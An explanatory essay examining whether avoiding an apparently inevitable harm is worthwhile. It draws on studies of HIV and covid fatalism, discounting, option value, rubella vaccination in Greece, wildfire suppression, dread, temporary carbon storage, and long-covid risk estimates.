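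Caution is also warranted, partly because the most fearful tenth included only 112 people. Those in the treatment villages went from 1.7 sex acts a week to 0.9, but those in the other villages went from 1.9 to 2.6, so nearly half of the difference comes from an increase among people who weren't given the information. Kerwin assigned the information at random, but he couldn't do the same with people's original beliefs, and the most fearful people were also older and had been sexually active for longer. The result held when he controlled for such differences. All the figures on sex are self-reported.

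His measure of risk multiplied two beliefs, one about how easily HIV passes between partners and one about how many attractive local people have it. When he separated them, the pattern followed the belief about how many people have HIV, although the information was about transmission. He attributes this to nearly half of the sample answering 100% to the question about transmission, which makes it hard to rank respondents by that belief.

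The size of the tipping point is a more serious problem for the model. The median person in the villages without the information thought that one unprotected act with a random partner carried a 40% risk, and at that risk the tipping point comes after two unavoidable acts. If people applied the formula to their own beliefs, most of the sample should have been fatalistic, but activity fell only among people whose beliefs were above about 80%. Kerwin's earlier analysis, *People think it's easy to contract HIV. That's a good thing, right?*, put the reversal at 75%. He suggests that people may instead use a rule of thumb, believing they are safe below some amount of exposure and certain to be infected above it.

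### The same idea tested on covid

A larger experiment tested whether people respond in this way to covid. From 26 to 29 March 2020, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 3,610 people online in the United States and Britain. They told one group that each infected person infects two others, told another group that the number was five, and gave a control group no figure. Both figures came from studies available at the time, when expert estimates ranged from one to six. Before the groups were told anything, participants guessed on average that each infected person infects 28 others.

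The group that heard "five" estimated, on average, that an infected person would infect about 26 people, and the group that heard "two" estimated about 21. Asked what they would do if the outbreak were still going on in two months, people in the "five" group were 2.6 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid meeting people at high risk from covid and 1.3 points less likely to say they would wash their hands frequently. Dividing by the difference in estimates, Akesson and colleagues report drops of about 0.5 and 0.26 percentage points for each additional person in the estimate. They found no clear effect on willingness to work from home.

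These are small changes in what people said they would do. In the group that heard "two", 94% intended to avoid people at high risk and 98% intended to wash their hands. The researchers didn't measure whether people followed through. They registered the experiment on 27 April (Akesson 2020, *Beliefs and behaviors about COVID-19*), a month after collecting the data, so the registration can't establish that they planned these comparisons in advance.

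Their explanation is close to the formula for one-time harms. If someone has a background chance *p* of catching covid even when they keep their distance, and socialising adds an independent chance *q*, then keeping their distance lowers their risk by *q*(1 − *p*). A more infectious virus raises both *q*, which increases the benefit of distancing, and *p*, which reduces it. If the two chances rise at the same rate, fatalism is possible only for someone who thinks that socialising would give them at least a 75% chance of catching the virus. For example, when both chances rise from 50% to 80%, the reduction in risk from distancing falls from 25 percentage points to 16.

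This explanation fits the experiment's clearest effect awkwardly, because people avoid meeting the elderly mainly to protect them. Akesson and colleagues reply that *p* and *q* could also be the other person's risks, so a grandson might visit his grandmother because he thinks she will catch covid from somebody anyway. They also acknowledge that participants may have doubted whether anyone could slow such an infectious virus. To check that participants had understood the figures as bad news, they asked how optimistic they were about the future, and higher estimates made participants less optimistic. The registry entry lists a question about participants' own chance of catching covid by the end of August, which seems more relevant.

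Kerwin cites this experiment as an echo of his concern about fatalism, but notes that it doesn't show the differences between people that his model predicts. In the model, a higher estimate of the risk makes people less careful if they already think infection is very likely, and makes everyone else more careful. When Akesson and colleagues split participants into three groups by their original estimates, higher estimates went with less willingness to take precautions in every case but one. The exception was hand-washing among people with the highest original estimates, the group in which the model predicts the strongest fatalism. The groups were too small for any of these results to be statistically significant, so they neither refute nor support the model.

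More recent studies of covid have not settled the matter. *Risk-driven or authority-based?*, a Chinese survey, found the usual pattern, that people who perceived more risk were more likely to wear masks, take tests and get vaccinated. It compared different people at the same time, so it can't show that perceived risk caused the precautions. *Individual feedback on risk for acquiring SARS-CoV-2 infection failed to change future risk behaviors* found that telling people in Japan their personal risk made no difference to what they did later. By January 2022, some participants who had been careful had started taking more risks. The paper suggests that they were tired of restrictions after two years. Fatigue and fatalism both make people less careful, and seeing someone go back to parties isn't enough to tell which is responsible.

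### Whether the fatalists were right

Rational fatalism is rational only in the sense that the behaviour makes sense given what the person believes, and in both experiments those beliefs were mostly far from true. If someone had unprotected sex ten times with an infected partner and each act carried a 74% risk, their chance of having escaped infection would be about one in 700,000, and further caution would be pointless. At the true risk of about 1 in 1,000, their chance of having escaped is 99%, so avoiding the next exposure has almost all of its original value, which a person who believed the 74% figure would lose by giving up caution.

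Repeated exposures aren't always separate chances. Someone who has slept with the same partner for years may worry that so many acts must have infected them by now. But if the partner doesn't have HIV, none of those acts carried any risk. Adding up the risk as if each act were with a new stranger greatly overstates the chance of infection. Someone who believes that an infected partner always transmits the virus the first time has no reason to use a condom the second time, because either the partner is uninfected or the virus has already been transmitted. Learning that the true rate is lower gives that person a reason to start using condoms.

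The basic model also leaves out the people a fatalist might infect. Someone who wrongly concludes that they must already have HIV, and stops taking precautions, can catch it and pass it on. Even if they are right, they may infect a partner who doesn't have it. Kerwin points out that altruistic people can be fatalistic too, if they think their partner must already be infected or soon will be, but they would need separate evidence for that belief.

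The model treats infection as a single harm that is equally bad whenever it occurs, so it leaves out the extra years of health people gain by being infected later. Believing the risk is high can explain why people stop being careful, but it would justify stopping only if those years were worth nothing.

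## What postponing a harm is worth

How much those years are worth depends mainly on how long the harm lasts. Suppose someone will certainly develop an incurable condition and will live to 80. They will be ill for fifty years if it starts at 30, but for thirty if it starts at 50. The later start spares them twenty years of illness, or 40% of the harm, even though they could never have escaped the condition. If the harm is instead a medical procedure followed by ten days of pain, delaying it from age 30 to 50 removes none of the pain, because it lasts ten days at either age.

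Postponement value is the gain from suffering the same kind of harm later instead of now. When a harm is certain to come exactly once, *Q* and *c* in the earlier formula are both 1, and the postponement value is *H*₁ − *d·H*₂. For the lasting condition, this is 50 − 30 = 20 years if later years count the same as earlier ones. For the procedure, it is 10 − 10*d* days, which is positive only if *d* is below 1.

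### Discounting for time alone

Economists usually discount later costs and benefits at a fixed annual rate. At 3% a year, a day of pain in twenty years counts as much as about 0.55 of a day now (1 ÷ 1.03²⁰). The table shows how much a twenty-year delay reduces the weight of each harm at different rates.

| Discount rate per year | Ten days of pain | Condition lasting until age 80 |
|---|---|---|
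| 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 1% | 18% | 46% |
| 3% | 45% | 58% |

Some of the usual reasons for discounting have little to do with time itself. A 30-year-old may die of something else before reaching 50, but that lowers the chance of the later harm, so it should be counted in *Q*. Money put aside today earns interest, which makes a later bill easier to pay, but this reason doesn't apply to harms such as pain, which can't be invested.

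Discounting for time alone means caring less about a pain merely because it comes later. Many philosophers reject this because the pain will hurt just as much when it arrives. Such discounting seems even worse when the later victims are other people. At 3% a year, one death today counts for as much as 19 deaths a century from now. Defenders reply that people are less closely connected to who they will be in twenty years than to who they will be tomorrow, and may reasonably care somewhat less about that later self. They also point out that, without discounting, tiny lasting benefits to later generations would outweigh almost any sacrifice by people alive now if the future is very long. These replies may justify some discounting, but they don't establish what the rate should be.

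The inevitability argument is therefore strongest when the harm is short and the person doesn't discount future harms. It is weak for a lasting condition at any of these discount rates. Someone who puts off the dentist because next year's pain matters less to them can't consistently claim that postponing pain gains nothing.

### When later is better

Even without discounting, a later harm may be milder. Suppose an illness now lasts ten days, but there is a 30% chance that within five years doctors will find a treatment that shortens it to two. Someone who will certainly catch it once can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.6 days of illness, if they catch it after those five years. The delay gains them 2.4 days. (Better treatment was Jha's reason for not catching omicron early.)

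Postponing a harm also gives people time to prepare, which is valuable only if they use it. A family who know that a flood will reach their house in ten years can move, while a family with ten hours' warning can carry some furniture upstairs. If the first family do nothing to prepare, the delay does not make the flood any less bad.

People who suffer a harm later can also learn from those who suffered it earlier. The hundredth patient to have a new operation has a more practised surgeon than the first and knows more about the side effects. Not everyone can have this advantage, because if all hundred patients waited for the others to go first, nobody would learn anything.

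Information is particularly valuable before a choice that people can't undo. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher studied this for the development of wild land. Suppose a government can build a dam that would permanently destroy a valley. The dam would be worth 10 this decade and 10 the next. Left alone, the valley is worth 8 this decade. Next decade it will be worth either 2 or 16, with equal chances, depending on how much people turn out to value it.

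| Plan | This decade | Next decade (average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Never build | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Build next decade whatever happens | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Wait, find out, then decide | 8 | 13 | 21 |

If the government compares only the first three plans, it builds now. But if it will learn the valley's value before the next decade, it can build when the value is 2, for a gain of 10, and leave the valley alone when the value is 16. The next decade is then worth 13 on average, which makes waiting the best plan. The information adds 3 to the total value of waiting, which would otherwise be 18. Economists call this addition the quasi-option value, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

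Waiting helps here only because the information might change the decision. If the valley's higher possible value were 9 instead of 16, the government would build the dam whatever it learned, so the information would be worth nothing. The information also has to arrive while the government waits. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stressed that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that learning happens whether or not anyone develops the land. If the only way to find out the valley's value were to build the dam, waiting would be worth 18 and building at once 20.

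Deliberately catching an incurable infection to get it over with is a choice of this kind, because it can't be undone, while someone who waits can still catch it later. How much that option is worth depends on whether they could act on what they learn in the meantime, such as by taking a vaccine or choosing a safer way to be exposed. If the harm will arrive on a fixed date and in a fixed form, more information can only help them prepare.

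### When later is worse

A delay can also make a harm worse, as Heinsalu argued it would for people whose covid infection was postponed to the peak of the epidemic. Suppose one infection gives complete immunity and timing itself doesn't matter. Preventing a case now is then worth *H*₁ − *Q·H*₂, where *H*₁ is the harm of being infected now, *H*₂ is the harm of being infected later, and *Q* is the probability of that later infection if the first is prevented. This value is negative if the later harm is bad enough.

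Chickenpox is usually mild in children and more severe in adults, and one attack normally gives lasting immunity. Suppose, for illustration, that an adult case is ten times as bad as a childhood case, and that a child who escapes infection now has a 20% chance of catching it as an adult. If the childhood case counts as 1, preventing it is worth 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1, so the child is worse off on average for having escaped. Some parents used to expose their children to chickenpox deliberately for this reason. A vaccine is much better because it prevents the adult illness without causing the childhood one.

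With rubella, or German measles, the difference is far greater. It is usually a mild disease, but infection in the first three or four months of pregnancy can cause miscarriage, stillbirth or congenital rubella syndrome, a set of serious birth defects. Suppose infection in early pregnancy is 1,000 times as bad as infection in childhood. Then even if a girl who avoids rubella in childhood has only a 1% chance of catching it in early pregnancy, avoiding it in childhood is worth 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or −9.

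*Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece* (Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam, 1999) describes something like this happening across a whole country. Around 1975, Greek doctors began giving one-year-old boys and girls a vaccine that covered rubella, but the government had no policy to reach most children or to protect young women. Coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s. This slowed the virus without stopping it, so many unvaccinated children grew up without catching it.

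In Athens, the share of pregnant women with no immunity to rubella rose from 12% in the early 1970s to 36% in 1990–91. In the 1993 epidemic, patients at health services around the city had an average age of 17, compared with about 8.5 for infections in the early 1960s, and 64% were 15 or older. Doctors reported fewer cases than in the 1983 epidemic, but more of them were in people old enough to have children. Investigators later confirmed congenital rubella in 25 babies, about 25 per 100,000 births. All had serious symptoms, and at least seven died within the year of the investigation.

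Greece had no regular surveillance for congenital rubella, so earlier cases probably went unrecorded. But Panagiotopoulos and colleagues say the 1993 outbreak was probably the largest in Greece since 1950, because an earlier epidemic of that size is unlikely to have gone unmentioned in medical journals or official records. The rise in the age of infection is large enough to be convincing.

The vaccine made the children who received it immune, but it put at risk those who neither received it nor caught rubella as children. For them, other people's vaccinations turned a mild early illness into a possible late one. The remedy was to vaccinate more people, which lowers *Q* for everyone. In the United States, where the programme reached far more of the population, the estimated number of babies with the syndrome fell from 20,000 in 1964 to 7 in 1983, according to *Vaccination policies*, an editorial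 published with the Greek study. So postponing infection by vaccinating only part of a population can be worse than doing nothing, even when eliminating the infection would be far better than either.

Wildfires are a less clear case. If a forest is going to burn eventually, a small fire now uses up fuel that would feed a larger one later. Suppose a small fire would do $1 million of damage, and there is a 50% chance that a severe fire will burn the same area later and do $20 million of damage. If the small fire would reduce the severe fire's damage by a fifth, letting it burn would prevent an expected $2 million of later damage (0.2 × 0.5 × $20 million), so putting it out is worth −$1 million. If the same fire were beside a town and would do $10 million of damage, putting it out would be worth $8 million.

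Foresters have known about fuel build-up for decades. Parisien and colleagues (2020), in *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities*, link it to wildfire risk in the places people most want to protect. Canadian fire agencies keep crews in or near towns, where they can reach fires while the fires are still small, and the shortage of past fires raises the risk to many of those towns.

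Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, studied a separate, immediate effect of firefighting. Firefighters can put out mild fires more easily than fierce ones, so the fires that escape them are mostly fierce. The researchers simulated millions of fires, comparing no firefighting with several kinds of it under the same weather conditions. With the most aggressive firefighting, the share of the average fire that burned at high severity more than doubled. Average severity rose by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3, as much as a century of drying from climate change produced in the model. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% with no firefighting.

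These figures can't show that putting out a fire today makes a future fire worse, because the simulation leaves out fuel build-up and no fire in it affects a later one. Putting out the mild fires raises the average severity of the rest, even if no fire burns more fiercely than it would have. Aggressive firefighting still reduced the total area burned in the model. Kreider and colleagues' case against putting out every fire depends partly on the view that mild fires do good, for example by clearing fuel. If that is right, *H*₁ is itself negative for some fires, and they should burn even if we ignore the future.

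Their preferred strategy is to let mild fires spread and fight the fiercer ones harder. In the simulations with different levels of drying, this reduced the share of each fire that burned at high severity by an average of 17% compared with no firefighting. They acknowledge that the strategy won't always be safe or possible, and that it would probably mean more frequent light smoke.

### Dread

People sometimes hurry towards a pain that waiting wouldn't make worse. The usual explanation is dread, the unpleasantness of waiting for something unpleasant. If *D* is the total dread that a delay adds, the postponement value becomes *H*₁ − *d·H*₂ − *D*. If the pain is short and the person doesn't discount, the first two terms cancel and only the dread is left, so it is better to get the pain over with.

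Berns and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological substrates of dread*, scanned people's brains while they waited for electric shocks. Given a choice, some accepted a higher voltage to avoid waiting. Even when there was no decision to make, activity in part of the brain's pain network rose at a different rate in these extreme dreaders than in milder ones as they waited. This fits the idea that the wait itself was unpleasant for them, though a scan doesn't measure suffering directly.

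Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) tested a wider range of delays in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*. They asked 35 people to choose between different numbers of moderately painful shocks to the hand, at different times up to about 15 minutes ahead, and then delivered the chosen shocks. The 33 participants who found the shocks unpleasant chose the larger number about a third of the time, because they generally preferred to have the pain sooner.

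Many participants preferred to get the pain over with, but preferences varied a great deal. Eight always took the earlier shocks, however many there were, and twelve more tended to. Seven ignored the timing and mostly chose the smaller number of shocks. Four preferred to have their shocks later, as ordinary discounting would predict. The last two preferred earlier shocks when the delays were short and later shocks when the delays were long.

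The choices also fitted a pattern in which dread is weak at first and rises as the pain approaches, so total dread didn't grow in proportion to the delay. If it did, a long enough wait would make even a minor pain unbearable. Suppose that dread in the last month before an operation is as bad as two days of pain, dread in the month before that is as bad as one day, and so on, halving with each month further back. Putting the operation off for a month then adds dread as bad as two days of pain. Putting it off for a year adds just under four days' worth, and no delay, however long, adds more than four. Someone who has already accepted a wait of several months therefore suffers very little extra dread by waiting longer.

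How people describe a pain to themselves also affects how soon they want it. When Story and colleagues presented the same shocks as a reduction from an expected maximum, participants chose the earlier shocks less often, though they still preferred them overall. If changing the description can remove some of the dread, it may be better than bringing the pain forward.

In *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, Dawson and Johnson (2026) looked for the same thing in ordinary life. They mention an older study by economist George Loewenstein, in which people would pay more to avoid a shock in a year than one in three days. Using British surveys of nearly 14,000 people between 1991 and 2024, they found that anticipating a loss lowers people's mood more than anticipating an equal gain raises it, and that people with a larger difference between these effects are less willing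 to take risks or to wait. These are associations, and Dawson and Johnson describe the support for their explanation as suggestive.

Dread is a real harm, and for a short pain on a known date it can be the only harm that depends on timing. It gives much less reason to bring a lasting harm forward. A person who brings an incurable illness forward from age 50 to age 30 replaces twenty years of dread with twenty years of illness, which makes sense only if the dread is as bad as the illness. If the harm can happen more than once, suffering it now may not end the dread.

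### Delaying a tonne of carbon dioxide

A version of this problem arises in climate policy. A company may pay to protect or plant a forest that stores a tonne of carbon dioxide, knowing that the forest will probably burn or be felled within decades and release it. Companies use such projects to offset their own emissions, so they and governments need to know what the delay is worth.

Groom and Venmans (2023), in *The social value of offsets*, worked out an answer from the way the climate responds. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the world within about five years, and the extra warmth then stays roughly constant for centuries. Storing a tonne for fifty years therefore keeps the world very slightly cooler for about fifty years, and the value of the delay is the damage that this cooling prevents. Let *S*₀ be the total damage from a tonne emitted now and *S*ₜ the total damage from a tonne emitted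 *t* years from now, each valued at the time of its emission. With a discount rate *r*, the delay is worth

*S*₀ − e^(−*rt*)·*S*ₜ.

Suppose a tonne emitted today does $100 of damage, the damage per tonne grows by 1.8% a year as the world gets hotter and richer, and the discount rate is 3%. A tonne emitted in fifty years does $246 of damage, which counts as $55 today. Delaying the emission by fifty years is therefore worth $45, or 45% of the value of preventing it permanently.

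This is close to the figures that Groom and Venmans calculate in *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions* (2024). The rows of the table differ in the yearly chance that the project fails or turns out to make no difference because the forest would have stood anyway.

| Yearly risk | Stored 10 years | Stored 50 years | Stored 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 44% | 70% |
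| 1.4% | 9% | 31% | 41% |
| 6% | 7% | 13% | 14% |

The 6% row is their worst case, which combines findings on tropical forest credits with a separate estimate of how often forests fail. At that risk, even a project meant to last forever is worth only 14% of a permanent removal.

The delay is worth nothing under a different way of pricing carbon. The French and British governments base their carbon prices on what it costs to meet a target, such as net zero emissions by 2050. In the cheapest plan for meeting a target, the price rises at the discount rate. A price of $100 that grows at 3% for fifty years becomes $448, which is worth $100 today when discounted at the same rate, so the formula gives zero. That makes sense if the target is all that matters, since a forest that releases its carbon before the target date does not help meet it. Groom and Venmans reply that this leaves out the damage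 from warming in the meantime. Balmford and colleagues (2023), in *Realizing the social value of impermanent carbon credits*, also reject the view that carbon storage has little value if it ends before the target date.

The more basic objection is that carbon dioxide lasts too long for any such comparison. Carbon Market Watch's *Mortgaging the atmosphere* (2023) describes the effects of emissions as effectively permanent, and concludes that storage must last at least many thousands of years to be physically equivalent to an emission. Brander and Broekhoff (2023), in *Methods that equate temporary carbon storage with permanent CO2 emission reductions*, add that long-term warming depends on the total emitted, and that a delayed tonne adds to the total like any other. They still think temporary storage is useful, because it can lower the peak temperature and allow more time for permanent measures,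 but they reject letting a company count it as cancelling an emission.

LSE's *The social value of offsets*, a summary of the 2023 paper, suggests that a developer could compensate for emitting one tonne by storing 2.5 tonnes for fifty years. During those fifty years the atmosphere holds 1.5 tonnes less than it otherwise would. After that, if nobody renews the storage, the developer has added one tonne to it overall, and the extra warming lasts for centuries. People alive in the first fifty years gain and everyone afterwards loses, and the gains balance the losses only because the calculation discounts the losses, which come later.

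The dispute over discounting matters much more for carbon emissions than for one person's illness. A person's life ends, so sparing them twenty years of illness out of fifty removes a large share of the harm at any discount rate. If a tonne of carbon dioxide did equal damage every year for a thousand years, a fifty-year delay would remove 5% of it without discounting. Preventing those fifty years of damage is still worthwhile if it is cheap, but it would take twenty tonnes delayed this way, not two or three, to make up for one tonne emitted permanently.

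More recent work has found that a delay can do some lasting good even if all the stored carbon returns to the air. Dickau and Matthews (2026), in *Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes*, used a climate model to test six amounts of temporary storage in each of eight possible futures. The storage lasted until 2056, and all the carbon returned to the air by 2100. The storage lowered the peak temperature in futures where the world reaches net zero and then removes carbon, but only postponed the warming in futures where emissions stay high.

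Oceans and frozen ground respond slowly, so what happens to them depends on how long the world stays warm as well as how warm it gets. In the model, about half of the largest reduction in ocean heating, and in the sea-level rise it causes, remained in 2300, two centuries after the last of the stored carbon had returned. With the most storage and the lowest emissions, storage prevented 8.8% of the loss of carbon from permafrost by 2100 and 6.5% by 2300. In the high-emission futures, these benefits were close to zero as a share of the total change by 2300. Permanent removal did better in every future, preventing up to 3.3 cm more sea-level rise. The results come from one fairly simple model, and Dickau and Matthews warn that if the carbon returns before the world reaches net zero, storage may delay peak warming without lowering it.

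Temporary storage may be a better match for a temporary harm. Methane causes a lot of warming soon after its release, but most of it leaves the atmosphere within a few decades. *Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions* (Venmans, Rickels and Groom, 2025) proposes storing carbon dioxide for 20 to 30 years to compensate for methane. Because the cooling and the warming happen at about the same time, few of the losses fall on later generations, and the amount of storage needed hardly depends on the discount rate.

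## Rare severe outcomes and the case of covid-19

The calculations so far have mostly given each harm a fixed size, such as ten days of illness. But many harms vary enormously in severity from person to person, and someone who is certain to suffer one isn't certain to suffer its worst form. Fauci made this distinction at a briefing in January 2022. According to NewsNation's *Fauci*, he said that virtually everybody would come into contact with omicron and probably catch it, but that vaccinated and boosted people had a very low chance of getting sick.

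Infection was close to certain for those people, but a severe outcome was not. Avoiding infection would spare them both the usual illness and a small chance of something much worse, such as long covid, and that small chance can matter more than the usual illness.

### Why the average case is worse than the typical one

Suppose 99 out of 100 people with an illness lose a week of health and the hundredth loses five years. The typical patient loses 7 days, but the average loss is about 25 days (0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 1,825), and more than 70% of it comes from the one bad case. Rare outcomes far worse than the typical one make up the severity tail. People deciding whether to avoid the illness should use the average, because they don't know which patient they will be.

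Harm usually has more than two possible sizes, and a common model for it is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. If that curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median harm is e^μ and the mean harm is e^(μ + σ²/2), so the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. With σ = 2, the mean is about 7.4 times the median, so if the median patient loses 5 days, the average loss is about 37 days. About 84% of patients lose less than the average, and the worst 1% account for about 37% of all the days lost. The ratio of mean to median is very sensitive to σ, rising from 1.6 when σ = 1 to 90 when σ = 3.

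This makes rare severe outcomes hard to judge from experience. If ten of someone's friends have had the illness, there is a 90% chance that none of them is among the worst 1% of cases. Hearing from all ten that it was nothing is therefore strong evidence about the median severity but very weak evidence about the mean. Asking strangers for their worst stories overrepresents severe cases. When Grace asked on Twitter about long covid, she received more than a hundred comments, mostly describing awful experiences. She recognised that people with bad cases were much more likely to answer, and concluded only that the worst cases were very bad and not vanishingly rare.

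### Running the same risk several times

A 1% chance of a severe result per infection adds up over repeated infections. Over five infections, the chance of at least one severe result is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. This assumes that each infection carries an independent 1% risk for everyone. If some people are more vulnerable than others, and stay that way, the overall chance is lower. The table compares three possibilities that all give a 1% risk for a first infection.

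| Who is at risk | Total risk over five infections | Risk from a second infection after escaping the first |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with a fresh 1% chance each time | 4.9% | 1% |
| 2% of people, with a 50% chance each time | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 1% of people, who are harmed every time | 1% | 0% |

If each infection carries an independent 1% chance of a severe outcome, that outcome behaves like a repeatable harm, and avoiding some infections substantially lowers a person's risk even if they can't avoid them all. Catching the illness twice instead of five times, for example, lowers the risk from 4.9% to 2.0%. If the same 1% of people are harmed every time, the first infection does all the damage, so the severe outcome behaves like a one-time harm.

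The last column of the table also shows why reinfection is difficult to study. In the second and third rows, second infections look safer than first ones, even though the first infection protected nobody, because the group that came through the first infection unharmed excludes the most vulnerable people.

### A bad tail later is as bad as a bad tail now

A small chance of a severe outcome doesn't by itself defeat the inevitability argument, because it increases the later harm as well as the present one. In the earlier formula for avoiding one exposure, *p*(*H*₁ − *c·Q·d·H*₂), multiplying both harms by 7.4 multiplies the answer by 7.4, so an answer of zero stays zero. Someone who is certain to suffer a harm exactly once, with the same odds of a terrible result whenever it comes, gains nothing by delaying it unless they value the time in between.

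When avoiding a risk now still has some value, though, the tail of rare severe outcomes multiplies that value. For example, avoiding one of the twenty-one parties saved an average of three hours of illness when the illness lasted ten days. If ten days is the median and the mean is 7.4 times as long, avoiding the same party saves nearly a day. The tail also matters when the harm can happen more than once, since each occurrence brings another chance of the worst result.

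The chance of a severe outcome may also fall over time. Suppose a new treatment halves the chance of the five-year illness in the first example, from 1% to 0.5%. The average loss falls from about 25 days to 16, so someone who was certain to catch the illness once gains an average of nine days by avoiding it until the treatment is available. The typical patient still loses a week, so a person who looked only at typical cases would miss the improvement.

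### Grace's reasons and Mowshowitz's replies

Grace gave five reasons to think covid was worth avoiding even for someone who expected to catch it eventually. Zvi Mowshowitz soon answered each of them, and their exchange covers most of the important points about the argument as it applies to covid.

Grace's friends assumed that infections after the first did almost no harm. She guessed that they were less harmful on average but far from harmless. Her evidence was a small survey that included three people with lasting problems who had caught covid at least twice. One blamed the first infection, one blamed the second, and one thought both had contributed. Mowshowitz pointed out that the third person was already seriously ill before a second infection only a month earlier, which left about one relevant case. He expected later infections to be less common and much less likely to be severe. He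 also noticed that people interpret such reports to fit what they already believe. People worried about long covid take them as a sign that reinfection is dangerous, while sceptics take them as a sign that people blame covid for unrelated illnesses.

Grace also argued that infection wasn't certain. Better tests, cleaner indoor air or a collapse in cases might let people avoid it without giving up too much. Mowshowitz thought the virus was there to stay, partly because animals carry it, but he agreed that nobody had been close to a 100% chance of catching it. He considered this an argument against precautions. Using deliberately rough numbers, he suggested that intense efforts might lower someone's chance of catching the virus by the end of the omicron wave from 75% to 25%, and so would deliver at most half the benefit of complete prevention.

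That reply shows that precautions are worth less than they would be if they always worked. But preventing an infection half the time is a large effect, and whether it is worth the trouble depends on how bad the infection is and how burdensome the precautions are.

Her third reason, which she illustrated with hand-washing, was that a worse disease would be easier to avoid because everyone would take more care. Mowshowitz countered that if people would react strongly to a really dangerous disease, their lack of concern is evidence that long covid isn't so bad. He thought that if it were that bad, everyone would know from casual observation.

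Casual observation would probably miss a risk of this size, however. Suppose someone hears about the health of 75 people who have had covid. If one case in 500 leads to serious long covid, there is an 86% chance that none of them has it. If the rate is one in 200, the chance is 69%. Most people would therefore hear of no serious cases at either rate, though they would notice a rate of 10%.

Grace also expected later infections to be better than earlier ones, as treatments, vaccines and knowledge improved. If she was going to catch covid every year for five years, an extra infection now would add one to the total, and it would be an especially bad one. Mowshowitz agreed, but thought that two years of waiting had already brought most of the improvement. He also thought that infection now prevents a large part of a later infection if people keep taking the same precautions, which is the offset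 in the formula. Delay could also leave people worse off if they didn't keep up their boosters, because their protection would have faded by the time they were exposed.

Finally, Grace saw value in waiting three months to see how her friends did before deciding how careful to be, since half of them seemed to be catching covid that month. Mowshowitz had agreed with waiting out the peak, but his reason was that hospitals were overloaded. He thought there was already plenty of data.

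Waiting for information can be valuable, as the dam example showed, but watching a few dozen friends reveals little about a rare outcome. If 30 friends catch covid and each has a 1% chance of a disabling result, there is a 74% chance that none of them has one, or 94% if each person's chance is 0.2%. Watching them would have been a good test for a risk of around 10%, because there would then be only about a 4% chance that all 30 escaped it. Grace said she especially wanted to know whether there was a macroscopic chance of really dire outcomes, and her friends were a reasonable sample for that.

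### Ninety days, or one chance in 500

Grace and Mowshowitz also disagreed about how much harm an infection did on average. Grace quoted a calculation by the writer Matt Bell for a 35-year-old woman with a 2.8% risk of lifelong long covid. Bell multiplied her 50 remaining years by 0.18 and by 0.028, which gives about 90 days of life lost per infection. The 0.18 matches the share of British long covid sufferers outside hospital who said it limited their activities "a lot". If that is its source, Bell gave the woman about a 0.5% chance of a severe lifelong condition and counted every year with it as a total loss.

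Mowshowitz estimated a 0.2% chance of serious, life-changing long covid for a healthy, boosted person below old age who caught omicron. He started with a 25% chance of any lasting symptom after a noticeable infection early in the pandemic. He cut this by about two-thirds for vaccination and a booster, then halved it three times, for infections without symptoms, for omicron, and for symptoms that go away. He cut the result by 60% for symptoms that aren't very bad, and then by a quarter for illnesses that people wrongly blame on covid. These factors multiply to about 0.3%, though he guessed that the true figure was below 0.2%. His more extreme assumptions gave a range from 0.007% to 0.8%.

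The two estimates are closer than they look. Bell made his when the delta variant was dominant, and halving his 0.5% for omicron, as Mowshowitz did, gives 0.25%. They differ mainly in how long they assume the condition lasts. A 0.2% chance of losing 50 years is an average loss of 37 days, while a 0.2% chance of losing five years is an average loss of less than four days. In early 2022, nobody had been ill with long covid for more than about two years, so neither estimate of the lasting harm was based on direct evidence.

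Mowshowitz did have a good reason to reject some of the more alarming claims. Grace had cited a large study in which people who survived covid had a 60% higher risk of dying over the next six months, or about 8 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. If half of all Americans had caught covid by then, that would mean about 4,000 extra deaths per million people. But the United States had recorded about 2,740 more deaths per million than expected, and confirmed covid deaths accounted for 2,600 of those. Mowshowitz concluded that people who caught covid, or had it diagnosed, were probably less healthy to begin with.

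He also noted that only about 0.8% of American disability claims over the previous year, some 16,000, were related to covid. This is weaker evidence, because his estimate of 0.2% becomes 1.2% without the reductions for boosters and omicron, and that would imply around two million serious cases among the Americans who had already caught the virus. Either even his estimate was much too high, or very few of the people affected had filed claims.

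### How many people caught it

Woodcock's prediction that most people would get covid came true quickly. Blood donations tested for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suggest that 48.8% of Americans aged 16 and over had caught the virus by the start of 2022 and 77.5% by the end of that year (Kekatos 2023, *1 in 4 Americans hadn't contracted COVID by the end of 2022*). According to *Detection of SARS-CoV-2 Reinfections Using Nucleocapsid Antibody Boosting*, more than 85% of American adults had caught it by the end of 2023. Grace's friends were right that they would probably catch it.

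They would have been wrong to think infection was bound to happen soon. By these figures, someone who had escaped covid until January 2022 had about a 44% chance of escaping it for another year (22.5 ÷ 51.2). That supports Grace's point that infection wasn't certain, which Mowshowitz also accepted. Donors may differ from other people, and the true number of infections would be higher because some donors lose their antibodies.

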